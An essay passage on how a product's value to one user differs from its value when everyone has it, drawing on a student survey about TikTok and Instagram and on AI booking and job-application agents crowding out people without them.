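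They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Students accepted or refused a series of amounts, knowing that a computer had already set an offer. A student selected for the study would receive that offer if it was higher than the amount they had demanded, and would otherwise keep the account and get nothing. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than the account was worth to them could lose them a good deal, and asking for less could commit them to a bad one.

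The students then answered the same question again, this time assuming that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate in exchange for payment. Finally, they chose between everyone deactivating, including themselves, and nobody deactivating. Those who preferred that everyone deactivate said how much money they would give up to make it happen, and those who opposed it said how much they would need to be paid to accept it.

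The table shows the average answers of people who used each platform. The right-hand column shows these answers in the notation for one-person trials, where Y_i(1,0) is the outcome for someone who has the product while nobody else does.

| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| If others keep it | $55 | $47 | Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(0,1) |
| If most others on campus leave | $39 | $37 | roughly Y_i(1,0) − Y_i(0,0) |
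| Compared with nobody on campus having it | −$24 | −$6 | Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(0,0) |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everybody to leave. Both answers make sense, because they compare using TikTok with different things. The $55 compares it with being the one student who is not on TikTok, and the −$24 compares it with a campus where nobody is. Subtracting gives the cost of being left out:

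Y_i(0,1) − Y_i(0,0) = −24 − 55 = −$79.

Willingness to pay therefore has the wrong sign as a measure of collective benefit whenever being left out harms people more than having the product benefits them. A company can raise what people will pay by making life worse for those who refuse. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone, which may increase iPhone sales by embarrassing those people.

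The middle row is the closest to a single-user trial. Someone who had TikTok while few others on campus did would value it at about $39, so the trial would be favourable even though the mass effect would still be −$24. Differences between early and late adopters make this mismatch worse. In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same researchers point out that people who adopt a platform while it is small have little fear of missing out, so they mostly join because they like it. People who would rather it did not exist join later, when staying away has become unpleasant.

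### How far to trust the students' answers

People disagreed a good deal more than the averages show. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. The shares were higher among non-users, 83 per cent of whom would have paid something to remove TikTok from campus and 56 per cent to remove Instagram, although only 25 non-users answered about Instagram.

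Selection affected the results too. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a possible deactivation. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The true average for Instagram users could therefore easily be positive.

The researchers never carried out a campus-wide deactivation. They had promised one only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, which they never did. They accept that their wording came close to deception. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of success at 45 per cent on average. Those who thought success more likely did not value the platform's existence more highly, so disbelief probably does not explain the negative answers.

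Four weeks without TikTok during a summer break is also a mild proposal. Only 33 per cent of users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with the 60 per cent who put a negative value on having it for those four weeks. Perhaps many would enjoy a break from it if everyone took one together, but would not want to abolish it.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. People still placed a clearly positive value on those apps when the alternative was that nobody had them, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. The wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology is therefore unlikely to explain the negative answers about TikTok and Instagram.

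Anyone could adapt these questions for a survey about AI agents, but the answers would capture only losses that people can recognize. A student can report missing out on a conversation about a video, but a French graduate without a caseworker could not know which vacancy had gone to someone with one, and a diner who finds a restaurant full cannot tell whether agents booked the tables. To measure losses that people cannot trace, researchers need to compare towns.

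### Booking services that ban agents

Restaurant booking is one of the first areas where people have complained of crowding by personal agents. In September 2026, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported that the booking service Resy would delete the accounts of people who used automated agents. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Resy acted after agents that kept refreshing its pages swarmed restaurants.

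An agent that checks a restaurant's website for a cancelled table every 30 seconds makes 2,880 requests a day. If 500 people want the same table and each has such an agent, the site receives 1.44 million requests a day, and each person still has one chance in 500. Anyone who checks by hand three times a day has almost no chance. In Project Deal, too, a better bargaining agent gained mostly at the other traders' expense. In both cases, a user's advantage depends on others not having an equally good agent, but the competition for tables also burdens the restaurant's website.

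Muse reached Britain in late November. Faisal describes a call to Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, who answers the phone himself. The caller sounded human but slightly off, and when Strauss asked, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." He told it never to call again. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that other British restaurants have also had trouble handling automated requests. In San Francisco, Barmann (2026) wonders in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* whether a person with "human fingers" can still get a sought-after table.

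These are complaints, and nobody has published a count of how many tables go to agents or how much longer other people now wait. People also competed for tables before personal agents existed. New York has banned third parties from selling reservations without the restaurant's consent, according to Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. That ban may not stop a personal agent that books a table for its own user, because the agent isn't reselling the reservation. In *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, Jackson (2026) asks how New York's rules on booking bots apply to the new apps.

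Not every ban on agents is a sign of congestion. Owen (2026), in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, summarises a report by The Verge that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons, and that Yelp lets in agents whose makers pay for its data. Resy itself allows some AI bookings, letting people find a table, choose a time and confirm it inside ChatGPT. It may allow these because the diner makes one request through a channel Resy controls, whereas an agent acting on its own might make thousands.

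### When wide use helps everyone

Much of what an agent does takes nothing from anyone. If it waits on hold with an insurer or finds a mistake in a bill, its user gets the time or money back whether or not the neighbours have agents too. Nearly everyone can use a product and still be glad it exists, as with navigation apps. In the student survey, even the few respondents who would have preferred a world without these apps mostly said they kept using them because they were useful or convenient.

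Agents could help even when people compete for the same jobs. Suppose that applying takes each of the 100 people ten hours by hand and one hour with an agent. If everyone uses an agent, each person still has a 50 per cent chance of getting a job, but together they save 900 hours. A trial that counted only job offers would miss this saving, which is the only benefit left once everyone has an agent.

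Better matching could also raise the number of people who get work. Suppose employers fill only 40 of the 50 jobs because suitable applicants never hear about the other ten. If everyone's agent finds the vacancies that suit its user, employers fill all 50 and the average chance of getting work rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The French results are consistent with this possibility. Outside weak labour markets, the estimated loss to graduates who weren't offered help was only 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 3, so the help may not have harmed them there.

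Applications that are quicker to write can undo part of the gain. If an application takes a tenth of the time, people may send ten times as many, and an employer who used to read 100 letters gets 1,000. The applicants then save no time, the employer loses some, and a careful letter no longer shows that the writer wants this job in particular.

Whether agents help or crowd each other out also depends on how businesses allocate scarce goods. A restaurant that gives a cancelled table to whoever clicks first rewards the fastest agent. If it instead drew lots each evening among all the accounts that had asked for a table, refreshing the page wouldn't help. The agent would still save its user a phone call, but someone who had asked by hand at lunchtime would have the same chance of getting the table.
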